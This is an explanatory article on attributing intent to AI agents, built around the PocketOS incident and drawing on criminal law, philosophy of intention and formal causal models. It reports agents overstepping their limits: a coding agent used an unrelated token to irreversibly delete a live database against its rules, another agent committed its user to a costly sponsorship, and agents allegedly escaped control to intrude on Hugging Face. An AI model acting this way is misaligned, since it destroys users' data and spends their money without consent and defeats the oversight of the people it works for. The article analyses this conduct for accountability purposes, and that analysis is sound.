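# Attributing intent to AI agents for access control and legal accountability

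## Background: permission, purpose and intent when software acts

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through tools, with little human direction at each step. Attributing intent to an agent's action means determining what the action was for and whose aim or knowledge it reflects. Some rules on data and computers allow a use for one purpose and forbid it for another, so applying them requires knowing the purpose. In much of criminal and tort law, the outcome of a case can depend on what a person meant or foresaw. Legislators and engineers made most of these rules with human actors in mind.

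### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool from Anysphere, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day.

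The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes before release, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It looked for an API token, a string of characters that a program sends with a request to prove it is authorized, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It used that token to send one command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, to delete a storage volume. The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system did not ask for confirmation. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that he had no idea it could delete anything.

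He also believed at first that the backups had been deleted with the volume and that his newest usable copy was three months old. He spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway, which kept separate disaster backups, restored the data on Sunday. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team did this within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). The deletion therefore caused a weekend of disruption, and the figures for lost data in Crane's post are out of date.

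Smaller accidents of the same kind followed. In September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Tom's Hardware reported in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* that another agent, asked by a law professor to renumber pages, had deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes.

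People arguing about PocketOS tended to treat three questions as one: whether the agent had permission, what the deletion was for, and who is accountable for it.

Railway's servers accepted the deletion request because the token was valid and allowed deleting volumes, but Crane had never agreed to the deletion, and the agent's written instructions pointed against it. The rule the agent cited afterwards forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Deleting a volume is not a command in Git, a tool for tracking versions of code, so the rule covers the deletion in purpose more than in wording. But Crane says PocketOS had also put its own explicit safety rules in the project's configuration. As Brinsa (2026) observes in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, a consultant's essay, the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had.

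People argued most loudly about who was responsible for the incident. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and put off discussing the model's maker. Cooper described a "rogue customer AI" holding a token with full permissions. Many people online blamed Crane himself, a reaction that Baba Aissa (2026) covered in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault") for the French site Numerama.

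### What access control checks

Ordinary access control starts from identity. The system establishes who is making a request, by a password, a key or a token. An administrator has usually given that identity a role, such as "administrator" or "member", and each role carries permissions, which are lists of actions that its holders may take on particular objects. On Railway, for example, an administrator can mark an environment as restricted, and ordinary members can then still send new code to it but cannot read its logs or settings. When a request arrives, the system works out something like

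allow or refuse = f(identity, action, object)

and acts on the result. Purpose is not one of the inputs. An engineer clearing out an old test volume, a thief, and an agent acting on a wrong guess all get the same answer if they present the same token and name the same volume.

In Railway's own account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that a client authenticates and calls an operation, and the operation runs. The agent got the same response that an automated deployment script would have got, and nothing malfunctioned in the narrow sense.

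Designers had reasons for leaving purpose out of access control. A request to delete a volume looks the same whatever the reason for it. A system could require a declared purpose, stated in advance in a policy, a request or a configuration, but the declared purpose may not be the real one. Leaving it out also did less harm while people sent the requests. As Abdelwahab puts it, a human running a command knows why they are running it, while an agent works from an interpretation of a task, and the interpretation can drift. Purpose does matter in privacy law, where the rule of purpose limitation allows the use of personal data only for specified purposes and compatible ones.

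In practice administrators use narrow permissions as a stand-in for purpose: if a token is for managing domains, let it do only that. Crane and Railway disagree about whether he could have had such a token. Crane writes that every Railway token is effectively "root", meaning all-powerful. Abdelwahab answers that tokens limited to a single workspace or a single project already existed, that the token in question had the widest scope available, and that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Both can be partly right. The narrower tokens, as Abdelwahab describes them, differ in where they work and not in what they can do there. A token confined to the staging environment would have stopped this deletion. It is much less clear that a token for managing the domains of the live service would have, because Abdelwahab's list contains no token restricted to domain operations.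 (He does list a separate login method for third-party apps, with finer permissions.)

After the incident, Railway also made its safeguard apply to every API deletion, regardless of its purpose. These deletions now take effect after 48 hours, as deletions in the dashboard already did, so an owner has time to undo them.

### Purpose, intention, motive and foresight

In data use and access control, purpose is the end for which someone accesses or uses data or a system. It belongs to the use, and someone can set it long before the use happens, as Crane did when he made a token for domains. Intention is the aim for which an actor chooses a particular act, and motive is the further reason that makes the aim attractive. An actor foresees a result if they expect the act to bring it about, whether or not they want it.

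The token's purpose was domain management, and the task's purpose was routine staging work. If an agent can have aims, which philosophers dispute, this agent's intention was to remove a volume and its motive was to get past the credential mismatch. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. If that is accurate, it did not foresee the loss of live data. But the model generated this explanation after the event, in answer to an angry question, so it is weak evidence of what led to the command.

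The deletion thus fell outside the token's purpose, though no one intended harm. Conversely, a disgruntled employee who used the same token to point PocketOS's web address at a competitor's site would have been acting within that purpose, domain management, while intending harm.

Lawyers have a test for separating what an actor aims at from side effects. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Report No. 2* (2017), a draft for a new criminal code in Washington, takes the test from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff. It asks whether the defendant would consider himself to have failed if the result had not occurred. At PocketOS, the agent's attempted fix would have failed if the volume had survived, but nothing the agent was trying to do would have failed if the live database had survived.

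The same report gives an example of foresight without desire. A children's rights advocate blows up a factory that relies on child labour, practically certain that the night guard will die but wishing that he would not. The advocate has direct intent to destroy the factory, meaning that they act in order to bring that result about. They have only oblique intent towards the guard's death, meaning that they are virtually certain it will follow but do not aim at it. Their good motive changes neither description, and in the Commission's draft an ulterior motive does not rule out a finding of purpose.

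### The four levels of the Model Penal Code

The most influential classification of mental states in American criminal law comes from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for legislatures that the American Law Institute adopted in 1962. Section 2.02 sets out four levels of culpability. The Supreme Court described them in *Borden v. United States* (2021), and the first three driving examples below come from the justices' opinions.

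| Level | State of mind about a result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the actor's conscious object | A driver steers straight at a neighbour he loathes, wanting to hit him |
| Knowledge | The actor is aware that the result is practically certain | A getaway driver sees a pedestrian in his path and drives on, though he would prefer a clear road |
| Recklessness | The actor consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | A driver takes a residential street at 80 miles per hour, aware of the danger, and hits a child |
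| Negligence | The actor should be aware of such a risk and is not | A driver reverses at speed out of a school car park without looking, and it never occurs to him that a child might be there |

Recklessness and negligence also require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, so ordinary carelessness is not enough. "Purpose" in the Code is a state of mind close to direct intent and is unrelated to the purpose of a token or a dataset. Knowledge of a result corresponds to oblique intent. In the Code, "intentionally" means purposely, while the Washington draft defined it as believing that a result is practically certain.

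A difference of one level of culpability can greatly change a sentence. In *Borden v. United States*, Borden faced at most ten years for illegally possessing a gun, but at least fifteen if his earlier conviction for reckless assault counted as a "violent felony". The Supreme Court held that it did not. ALI's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* (2021) summarizes Justice Kagan's plurality opinion as treating recklessness and negligence as insufficient concern with a risk, in contrast to a deliberate choice made in full awareness of the harm. Where a statute names no level of culpability, the Model Penal Code requires at least recklessness.

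The Code applies its levels to each element of an offence separately, which matters for cases like PocketOS. Suppose a human engineer did exactly what the agent did, and the offence was destroying a company's live data. He deleted the volume purposely, but he was mistaken about whether it held live data, so he lacked knowledge of that fact. Under the Code, awareness of a high probability that a fact exists can amount to knowledge of it, but not if the person actually believes the opposite. Whether he was reckless or negligent depends on what "guessed" means. If he realised that he was guessing about a destructive command and ran it anyway, he looks reckless, but if the risk never occurred to him, he was at most negligent.

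Courts cannot observe a person's intent directly. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, cite *Morissette v. United States*, where the Supreme Court required criminal intent and accepted that courts ordinarily infer it from circumstantial evidence. In one example from the Washington report, a man used an accelerant to set fire to a house in the early morning while people slept inside, and the court thought it reasonable to infer that he knew they would suffer grievous burns. In another, the defendant said "I hope she's dead" twice as he started to leave the room, and the court found that the remark and his behaviour were ample evidence of intent to kill.

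Gervais and Nay draw an optimistic conclusion from this. They argue that if intent in law has never been a report on inner states, courts can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes without deciding whether it has a mind. They are right about how courts proceed, but the inference in the arson case depends on everybody knowing that fire endangers sleeping people. Abdelwahab doubts that agents have the equivalent knowledge about servers. He writes that a human knows "production" and "staging" mean different things, while an agent often does not, or misunderstands the difference. Conduct that would convict an engineer of recklessness is therefore weaker evidence about an agent, at least until somebody shows what that agent reliably knows.

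### Four holders of intent

The Code cannot apply to the agent directly, because it defines an act as a bodily movement and its definition of "person" covers only human beings and, where relevant, corporations and unincorporated associations. A court that wants to find a culpable state of mind has to look among the people and companies around the software. It has three places to look there, and the agent itself is a fourth for those who think its own aims count.

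The user gives the agent its task. The deployer puts the agent to work and chooses which systems it can reach and with what credentials. The developer builds the agent, and there may be more than one. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* lists Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic as developers in the PocketOS case, and PocketOS and Crane as deployers. Railway, which ran the system the agent acted on, had none of these roles, but its design choices clearly bear on the blame. The database's automatic classifier lists the AI as the cause and marks the incident "unintentional", but does not specify whose intention was missing.

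PocketOS, which was both user and deployer, wanted routine staging work done and had left a token in a file without knowing how powerful it was. Anysphere advertised guardrails against destructive commands. According to Crane, a member of its team had acknowledged a critical bug in one of its restrictions the previous December, so the company had some warning that agents could override instructions. Only the agent had anything resembling an aim to delete the volume, and by its own account it was wrong about what the volume was. On the published accounts, nobody involved both knew that the command would reach live data and wanted it sent.

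Brinsa gives a clearer example of the same dispersal. A user asks an agent to draft a reply to a customer's complaint. The deployer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the developer has set the workflow to send emails without confirmation. If the agent sends out private information, no single instruction explains the disclosure.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, wants to leave the agent off the list. According to Brinsa, he told a Reuters event in September 2026 that he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", and that where companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed it had done what it was told. PocketOS does not fit that description, because nobody told the agent to delete anything. "It did what it was told" therefore does not work as a general rule for finding the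 responsible human, though this does not mean that the agent should answer for the deletion.

Sometimes one party fills all the human roles. OpenAI faces two suits in California over a July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A public-interest law nonprofit alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were running amok without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The state's attorney general alleges unsafe testing and more than 80 escapes from control, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026). If OpenAI was testing its own agents, there was no separate customer between the company and the intrusion, and the nonprofit's case focuses on what OpenAI knew beforehand.

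## Whether an AI agent can have intentions

Saying that the PocketOS agent meant to remove a volume assumes that software can have intentions. Philosophers disagree about that, partly because they disagree about what an intention is in people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Intention* (2009) starts from three uses of the word. A woman may intend to sell her house next spring, paint the kitchen with the intention of selling, and paint it intentionally. Direct intent in law is closest to the second use, the intention with which someone acts, which *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines mathematically. Theories differ over which use explains the others, so an AI agent can meet the criteria of one theory better than those of another.

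The PocketOS agent makes a fair test because it kept going when it hit a credential mismatch.

### Dennett and prediction

Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) argues that a thing really has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts a wide range of its behaviour. Dennett calls this way of predicting the intentional stance. The predictor works out what the thing ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. A chess computer meets this standard, and a thermostat just about does. Dennett distinguishes the intentional stance from predicting a thing's behaviour from physics, which requires knowing what it is made of, and from the design stance, which requires knowing only what it is for, as when someone predicts that an alarm clock will ring at the set time.

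A lectern does not qualify as having intentions, because taking the intentional stance towards it adds no predictive power. One could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everybody knew that already.

The intentional stance works well for the PocketOS agent's first steps. Most engineers, told only that an agent was trying to finish a staging job, could search files and lacked a working credential, would have guessed that it would look for another one. Nobody could have worked that out from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. The deletion is harder to explain this way, because a rational agent would have checked what the volume held before destroying it, and this one, by its own account, did not. The stance therefore gives no clear answer about what the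 agent believed about the volume, which a court would particularly want to know. Dennett accepts that for people too, there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs they hold when their behaviour falls short of rationality.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives a reason to expect more such gaps with language models. An observer can take a dog's drives for granted and infer its beliefs from its behavior, but a language model's drives are uncertain too. The deletion is equally consistent with an agent that wanted to clear the mismatch safely and believed the volume was staging data, and with one that would do anything to clear the mismatch and had no view about the volume. The written task narrows the possibilities, but it does not show what the agent would have sacrificed to complete it.

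In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), Christian List also uses intentional explanations, but he treats their success only as evidence that a system is an agent, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive and not the ability itself. He adds that a system controls an action only if its goal or belief makes the difference. The action would not have happened without that goal or belief, and with it would also have happened in similar circumstances. Whether this condition holds is a more useful question to ask about PocketOS, because somebody can rerun the job with a working credential and see whether the volume survives.

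### Anscombe's question

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe argues that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that calls for a reason for acting. The question does not apply if the actor can truthfully answer that he was not aware he was doing that. Since one action has many descriptions, a man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's plank, in which case he saws Smith's plank unintentionally.

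In Anscombe's best-known example, a man pumps poisoned water into a house. He moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the cistern, and fills the cistern to poison the people inside. Asking "why?" about each description leads to the next. *Anscombe’s Intention*, a teaching essay from the University of Notre Dame, adds descriptions that fail the test. For example, when asked why he is tapping out a rhythm with the pump handle, the man says he had not realised he was.

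The same chain of reasons applies to the PocketOS agent. It sent the command in order to delete the volume, deleted the volume to clear the mismatch, and cleared the mismatch to continue the staging work. Asked why it destroyed the live database, it could only answer that it had not known it was doing so. A human engineer who made the same mistake would give the same answers.

It is hard to know how far to trust an agent's explanations of its actions. Anscombe thinks that people know what they are doing without observing themselves, but a language model can produce a fluent reason for whatever appears in its transcript, and would probably do so even for a command that somebody else had pasted in. In an example of Anscombe's, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopper's list doesn't match his basket, the mistake is in what he bought,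 whereas if the detective's list doesn't match, the mistake is in what the detective wrote. A plan that steers what an agent then does resembles the shopper's list, while the explanation the PocketOS agent wrote for Crane afterwards is more like the detective's.

Giving trustworthy answers cannot be a requirement for having intentions, though, because Anscombe attributes intentions to animals, which give no answers at all. An actor's own words also don't always settle whether an action was intentional. Suppose the man at the pump knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. For Anscombe, this reply is not one of the answers that mark an action as intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still counts the poisoning as intentional, although he neither wanted nor intended the deaths. Lawyers have a separate term for his state of mind, oblique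 intent, and do not have to resolve that dispute.

### Bratman on plans

In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), Michael Bratman starts from intentions for the future. He calls people "planning creatures" whose plans play a role that desires cannot. Someone who knows there is time for only one can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, but cannot rationally intend to do both.

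Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) uses a trip home to illustrate how intentions guide planning. He intends to fly on Sunday evening, so he has to work out how to reach the airport. He also intends to meet a friend in the afternoon, which rules out the afternoon limousine before he weighs his options, and he chooses between a cab and a bus. He will not normally reconsider the decision to fly, and he counts this resistance to reconsideration as a defining feature of intention. He must think again if he learns that he cannot fly. But if he arrives at a theatre and finds the tickets more expensive than he expected, rethinking the evening may not be worthwhile.

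Coding agents show something like this. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe them dividing a task into subgoals, writing a plan, running tests and trying again when a step fails. The PocketOS agent persisted, but its commitments did not filter its options. An engineer committed to PocketOS's safety rules would not have considered an unrequested deletion as a way past a credential error.

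*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a similar failure. A man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and while he slept it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Both agents kept the goal but dropped the limits on how to reach it, which by Bratman's standard is half of an intention. Yao uses Bratman's theory to find where a person's plan and an agent's actions diverged, but denies that current systems have normative commitments at all.

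Bratman also distinguishes what people intend from what they do intentionally. In his example, someone plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. She knows the machines are linked so that she cannot hit both. She hits the first target through skill, as she was trying to, so she hits it intentionally. But if she intended to hit that target, she must equally have intended to hit the other, and it would be irrational to intend both when she knew she couldn't hit both. Since it was not irrational to try for each, Bratman concludes that she intended neither hit. He thinks concern with responsibility can affect which actions we call intentional without changing our account of the actor's mind. A court could likewise classify an AI agent's act as intentional for some legal purpose while saying very little about what went on inside the agent.

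### Searle's objection

John Searle would reject all of these as ways of finding intentions in software. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he discusses intentionality, the philosophers' word for being about something, of which intentions are one kind. "I am thirsty" reports a real state that includes a desire to drink, and Searle calls its intentionality intrinsic. "My lawn is thirsty" is a figure of speech, so the lawn has only as-if intentionality. The French sentence for "I am very thirsty" has derived intentionality, because it gets its meaning from the people who use French. Searle argues that if describing a thing as if it had desires were enough to give it a mind, a falling stone would want to reach the centre of the earth.

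Dennett's point about the lectern shows why we need not attribute intentions to a stone, since physics already predicts its fall, but it does not resolve Searle's doubt about software. Searle concludes that his dog is thirsty because it behaves as if thirsty and has eyes, skin and nerves that work much like his own, whereas an AI agent shows only the behaviour.

On Searle's view, the words in the PocketOS agent's log had derived meaning, and the agent only behaved as if it intended to complete its task. This doesn't help predict what the agent would do next, because careful and reckless agents have the same status. Derived intentionality fits the staging job, whose aim came from a person, but it fits the deletion badly. According to the published accounts, nobody wanted that volume removed, so the deletion had no human aim to derive from. Searle would presumably answer that the deletion had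 no aim. But then he would need another word for the difference between a command that served the agent's task and a random slip.

### Recent arguments about language models

Some recent philosophers agree with Searle's conclusion. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a model's words could have literal meaning only if the model had certain intentions, which it cannot plausibly have. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the kinds of agency that people ascribe to them. It considers a theory that a model's words refer to things because the model produces them by mapping its internal states onto the world. It responds that the model need not be doing this mapping intentionally.

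*AI Wellbeing* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about language agents. It argues that, on a wide range of theories, such an agent can have beliefs and desires because it can store its goals and its description of the situation as English sentences and act on them.

Goldstein and Levinstein ask first whether models represent the world and then whether they have stable dispositions to act. They are confident that models do represent the world. One of their examples is a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. Using only the model's internal activity, a second program could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%.

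Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question of action open. They have three reasons for doubt. Users set an agent's goals, each session starts from nothing, and training, built-in instructions and the user's requests can influence the agent's behaviour in conflicting ways. The first reason seems weak, since employees also get most of their goals at work from someone else. The second no longer applies to some products, such as OpenClaw, which Yao describes as keeping memories between sessions. Goldstein and Levinstein worry most about instability. A slight change in the wording of a request can change a model's behaviour a great deal, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by whatever means are available.

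They suggest two possible replies. Perhaps each session is a separate agent, so that one playing chess has no interest in the poetry another was writing. Or perhaps all the sessions share one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and the model does not always say what it believes. If each session is a new agent, the PocketOS deletion is little evidence of what the next session will aim for, but if all sessions share a goal, it is a reason to worry about every customer's agent.

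### The model as a player of characters

Instability is less puzzling if the model is simulating characters. Keeling and Street (2026) use "characters" for the person-like things that a language model can simulate, and ask whether characters have beliefs, desires and intentions. Illusionists answer that a character is only a projection in the user's mind. Jonathan Birch, whose version of illusionism they discuss, argues that no single continuing mind can be the character, because several models may contribute to the same character in one conversation. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) similarly compares learning from a chatbot with learning from fiction.

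On the character view, the model plays the part of a coding assistant, and the wish to fix the staging environment belongs to that assistant, much as the wish to kill Duncan belongs to Macbeth and not to the actor. This view explains the agent's confession well, because a contrite assistant would write such a thing to an angry customer. The confession is then part of the role and should not be taken as testimony.

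The comparison with an actor works less well for actions. The actor playing Duncan is not harmed, but the command actually deleted the volume, which a projection in somebody's mind could not do. If an actor stabbed a colleague with a real knife because the script called for it, a court would disregard the character's motives and ask what the actor knew. The coding assistant may have no performer behind it with knowledge or aims of its own. If it does, somebody has to find out what those aims are. If it does not, only the character's aim is left to explain the deletion, and calling that aim fictional does not make the explanation less useful.

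### What the intention would belong to

A model's weights are a poor candidate for the owner of an intention. One set of weights can serve thousands of conversations at once, so it would have to intend everything done in all of them, such as deleting a volume in one and repairing a backup in another. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a single conversation may pass through several machines. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists two other candidates from David Chalmers's work, a virtual instance of the model and the thread that ties one conversation together. A forum post, *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, compares the virtual instance to an Amazon shopping cart, which is still one cart although it runs on many machines around the world.

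In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says we talk to a virtual entity bound to the memory of a conversation. He calls it a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, leaving open whether it is a real agent with real beliefs and desires. Congdon thinks philosophers will eventually have to answer that question.

A conversation is too narrow a unit to attribute intentions to when an agent has tools. The PocketOS agent's aim depended on Claude's weights, Cursor's instructions, PocketOS's task and a token that happened to be in a file. Without the token, it could not have deleted the volume. List attributes agency to the whole AI system rather than the device, just as we say that a person decides, not her brain. The best candidate for having intentions is therefore one run of the model together with its instructions, memory and tools.

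A single run of an AI agent would be difficult to treat as a defendant because it may end when the session closes, and anyone who questions a new session the next day is questioning a different run. The run's parts also come from the developer, the deployer and the user, so an intention of the whole run is not automatically an intention of any of them. Investigators can, however, change one part at a time and see whether the run's aim changes.

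### Whether a stance can support blame

Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, points out that Dennett requires little for ascribing beliefs to an object. An observer decides on practical grounds, whether or not the object really has them. Dennett himself, in *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), counts any suitably predictable system as an intentional system "whatever its innards". This is a loose basis for blame, because a prosecutor could describe an agent as pursuing its goal by forbidden means, while the defence could use the same log to describe a program executing a faulty step.

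Dennett replies that observers are free to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it works is an objective fact. He imagines Martians who can predict every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors. They would still miss something real if they did not see that quite different movements would have placed the same order. This is a good answer to the objection that the observer invents the pattern, but it does not connect the pattern with blame. A chess computer is an intentional system, yet people do not resent it for capturing their pieces. The stance is also least reliable where conduct was careless or confused, as it was at PocketOS.

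Lawyers also reply that courts already ascribe intent to corporations. Gervais and Nay add that courts impute intent as well as infer it, and sometimes resort to fiction, depending on the rule's purpose. These practices do little to justify blaming software. A corporation has employees whose knowledge a court can attribute to it, and its money and continuing existence give a fine some effect. A single run of an agent has no employees, money or continuing existence.

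Gervais and Nay would attribute an agent's conduct to identifiable human principals rather than put the agent itself on trial. The looseness of the stance then does little harm, as long as the stance only describes what the conduct was directed at and the fault lies in the principal's own knowledge or carelessness. It would do a lot of harm if a court treated the agent's apparent intent as the company's when nobody there shared it, because the guilty state of mind would then come from how an observer describes a program.

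### What courts and access systems have to settle

In a case like PocketOS, a court needs to establish what the command was meant to achieve, what information the agent had when it sent the command, and what the people around the agent knew and had allowed. It does not need to decide whether the agent was conscious or whether its beliefs were real or quasi-beliefs.

Yao goes further, calling both the user's mental state and the model's internals dead ends, and would rely instead on the log of the interaction. That is too pessimistic about users, because courts routinely infer intent from circumstances. It may also be too pessimistic about models, because researchers can inspect a model's internal activity far more completely than anyone can inspect a person's.

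Access control depends less on whether an agent has intentions. Before carrying out the deletion, a system could have checked whether the staging task called for removing a storage volume, without a theory of the agent's mind. Engineers can still use Dennett's method to guess what an agent will try when its own credential fails. But they do have to decide what counts as the agent, because an administrator must grant each permission to something. If the administrator grants it to a model by name, it covers every run of that model, including runs with other instructions and other users. A permission granted for one run and one task expires when the task is done.

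## Formal definitions of intention

Some computer scientists have defined intention precisely enough to calculate whether an agent had one. They start from the idea that if an agent acts in order to get a result, it would lose that reason for acting if the result were certain anyway. Ward and colleagues give the example of Alice, who waters her plants to make them grow and would stop if they were sure to grow without her. (Privacy researchers define the purpose of a data use in a related way, by the plan it belongs to.)

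No definition of intention is generally accepted. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) lists a consensus definition as an open problem and cites a textbook on multi-agent systems that calls the attempt "the road to hell".

### Causal models and counterfactuals

A causal model is a set of variables with equations that show how some of them depend on others. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, illustrate it with the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people on the main track unless a bystander pulls a lever, which sends it onto a side track where it will kill one man. Let A be 1 if the bystander pulls the lever and 0 if not. Two equations, with 1 for death and 0 for survival, describe the results:

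five die = 1 − A

one dies = A

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. To work one out, a modeller replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and solves the model again with the other equations unchanged. Setting A to 0 shows what would have happened if nobody had touched the lever. The modeller can also fix a result, such as the five surviving whatever happens to the lever. This may not correspond to anything in the real world, but it separates two kinds of bystander. One who pulled the lever to save the five would have no reason to pull it if they were already safe, but one who wanted the man on the side track dead would still pull it.

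Defining causation also requires counterfactuals, but the simplest test, which asks whether the outcome would have happened without the action, fails. Suppose Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock, and Billy would have shattered it with his own rock if she had not thrown hers. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter, even though it would have shattered without her throw. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition correctly counts her throw as a cause because it holds fixed the fact that Billy did not throw, and in that case the bottle would have stayed intact without Suzy's throw.

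An agent may not know which causal model is correct, so the definitions use the probability it assigns to each possibility. They also use its utilities, which are numbers for how much it values each complete outcome. They assume the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by the probabilities.

### Intended results and side effects

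A hypothetical agent in a position like that of the agent at PocketOS can either delete a storage volume, which finishes its task today but destroys the backups, or ask a human, which finishes the task tomorrow and destroys nothing. It values finishing today at 10, finishing tomorrow at 8 and losing the backups at −1.

| Situation | Delete | Ask |
|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 10 − 1 = 9 | 8 |
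| "Done today" certain under both options | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 |
| Loss of backups certain under both options | 10 − 1 = 9 | 8 − 1 = 7 |

The agent deleted the volume because deleting scored 9 and asking scored 8. If the task were going to be finished today whatever the agent did, asking would score higher, 10 to 9, so the agent deleted the volume in order to finish today. If the backups were going to be lost whatever the agent did, deleting would still score higher, 9 to 7. The loss gave the agent no reason to delete, so the agent did not directly intend it.

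Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner state the test in general form. Write EU(a) for the expected utility of the action a that the agent took. The agent intended to affect a set of variables O if there is a set O′, containing O, such that

EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′, with O′ fixed at the values that a would give it)

and no smaller part of O′ satisfies the inequality. The maximum runs over the alternatives a′ in a chosen reference set. In the example, O′ contains only the completion date, and the inequality is 9 ≤ 10. Fixing the date and the backups together also satisfies it, since asking would then score 10 − 1 = 9. The requirement that O′ be as small as possible keeps the backups out, because the date is enough without them.

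O′ can be larger than O because some agents have more than one sufficient reason to act. Suppose Louis wants Rufus and Sibella dead and plants a bomb at the table where they will have lunch. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. Under a test that fixed one death at a time, he would count as intending neither. Only fixing both deaths removes his reason to plant the bomb, so each death counts as part of what he intended.

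This definition identifies the variables an agent intends to affect, and a further condition identifies the values it intends them to take. An agent intends a particular value if it intends to affect the variable, thinks the value is possible, and could not get a better value from its action. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives. If the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death, because the surgery could have led to a better value, survival.

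Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame separately. Compared with an alternative action, an agent's degree of blameworthiness for a result is

δ × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

where δ is how much more likely the agent's action made the result, and a larger N gives costs less weight. Deletion raises the chance of losing the backups from 0 to 1, and asking costs a day's delay, worth 2 to the agent. With N at 10, its blameworthiness for the loss is 0.8, although it did not intend the loss.

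The probabilities in this formula need not be the agent's own. If a lazy doctor prescribes a drug without reading the warnings, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities he would have assigned if he had read them. The choice matters for the PocketOS agent, which wrote that it had guessed. The agent might be largely excused if its own estimate of the risk were used, but not if the estimate came from an engineer who had looked up the volume.

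### Side effects the agent expects

*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) applies this definition to a standard example from English law. A plane's owner plants a bomb on it to collect the insurance, knowing that the passengers will die. Ashton assigns a value of 100 to the payout, 1 to going shopping instead, and some negative number to the deaths. If the passengers were going to die anyway, the owner would still plant the bomb for the money, so he did not directly intend their deaths.

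English law can still treat this as murder. Under the direction in *R v Woollin*, jurors may infer intention only if they are sure that death or serious injury was a virtual certainty and that the defendant appreciated this. Ashton turns the idea into a formula. An agent that directly intends some result G by doing a also obliquely intends a separate result X if either

P(X, if it does a) > C

or

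P(X, if it does a and G follows) > C

where the probabilities are the agent's own and C is a threshold between 0 and 1. An agent that was nearly certain of losing the backups when it deleted the volume therefore obliquely intended the loss.

The condition about G covers cases where the means will probably fail. Ashton imagines a bomb with a 1.5% chance of exploding. The passengers will probably survive, but if the owner achieves his aim, they will almost certainly die, which is enough for oblique intent. Likewise, an agent that expected a server to reject its deletion command four times out of five would still obliquely intend the loss of the backups if it knew they would be lost whenever the command worked.

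The formula does not require utilities, so it is easier to apply than the test for direct intent. But Ashton does not set a value for C, and the legal meaning of the result depends on that value. "Virtually certain" implies a value close to 1. If C were 0.3, the formula would describe something closer to recklessness.

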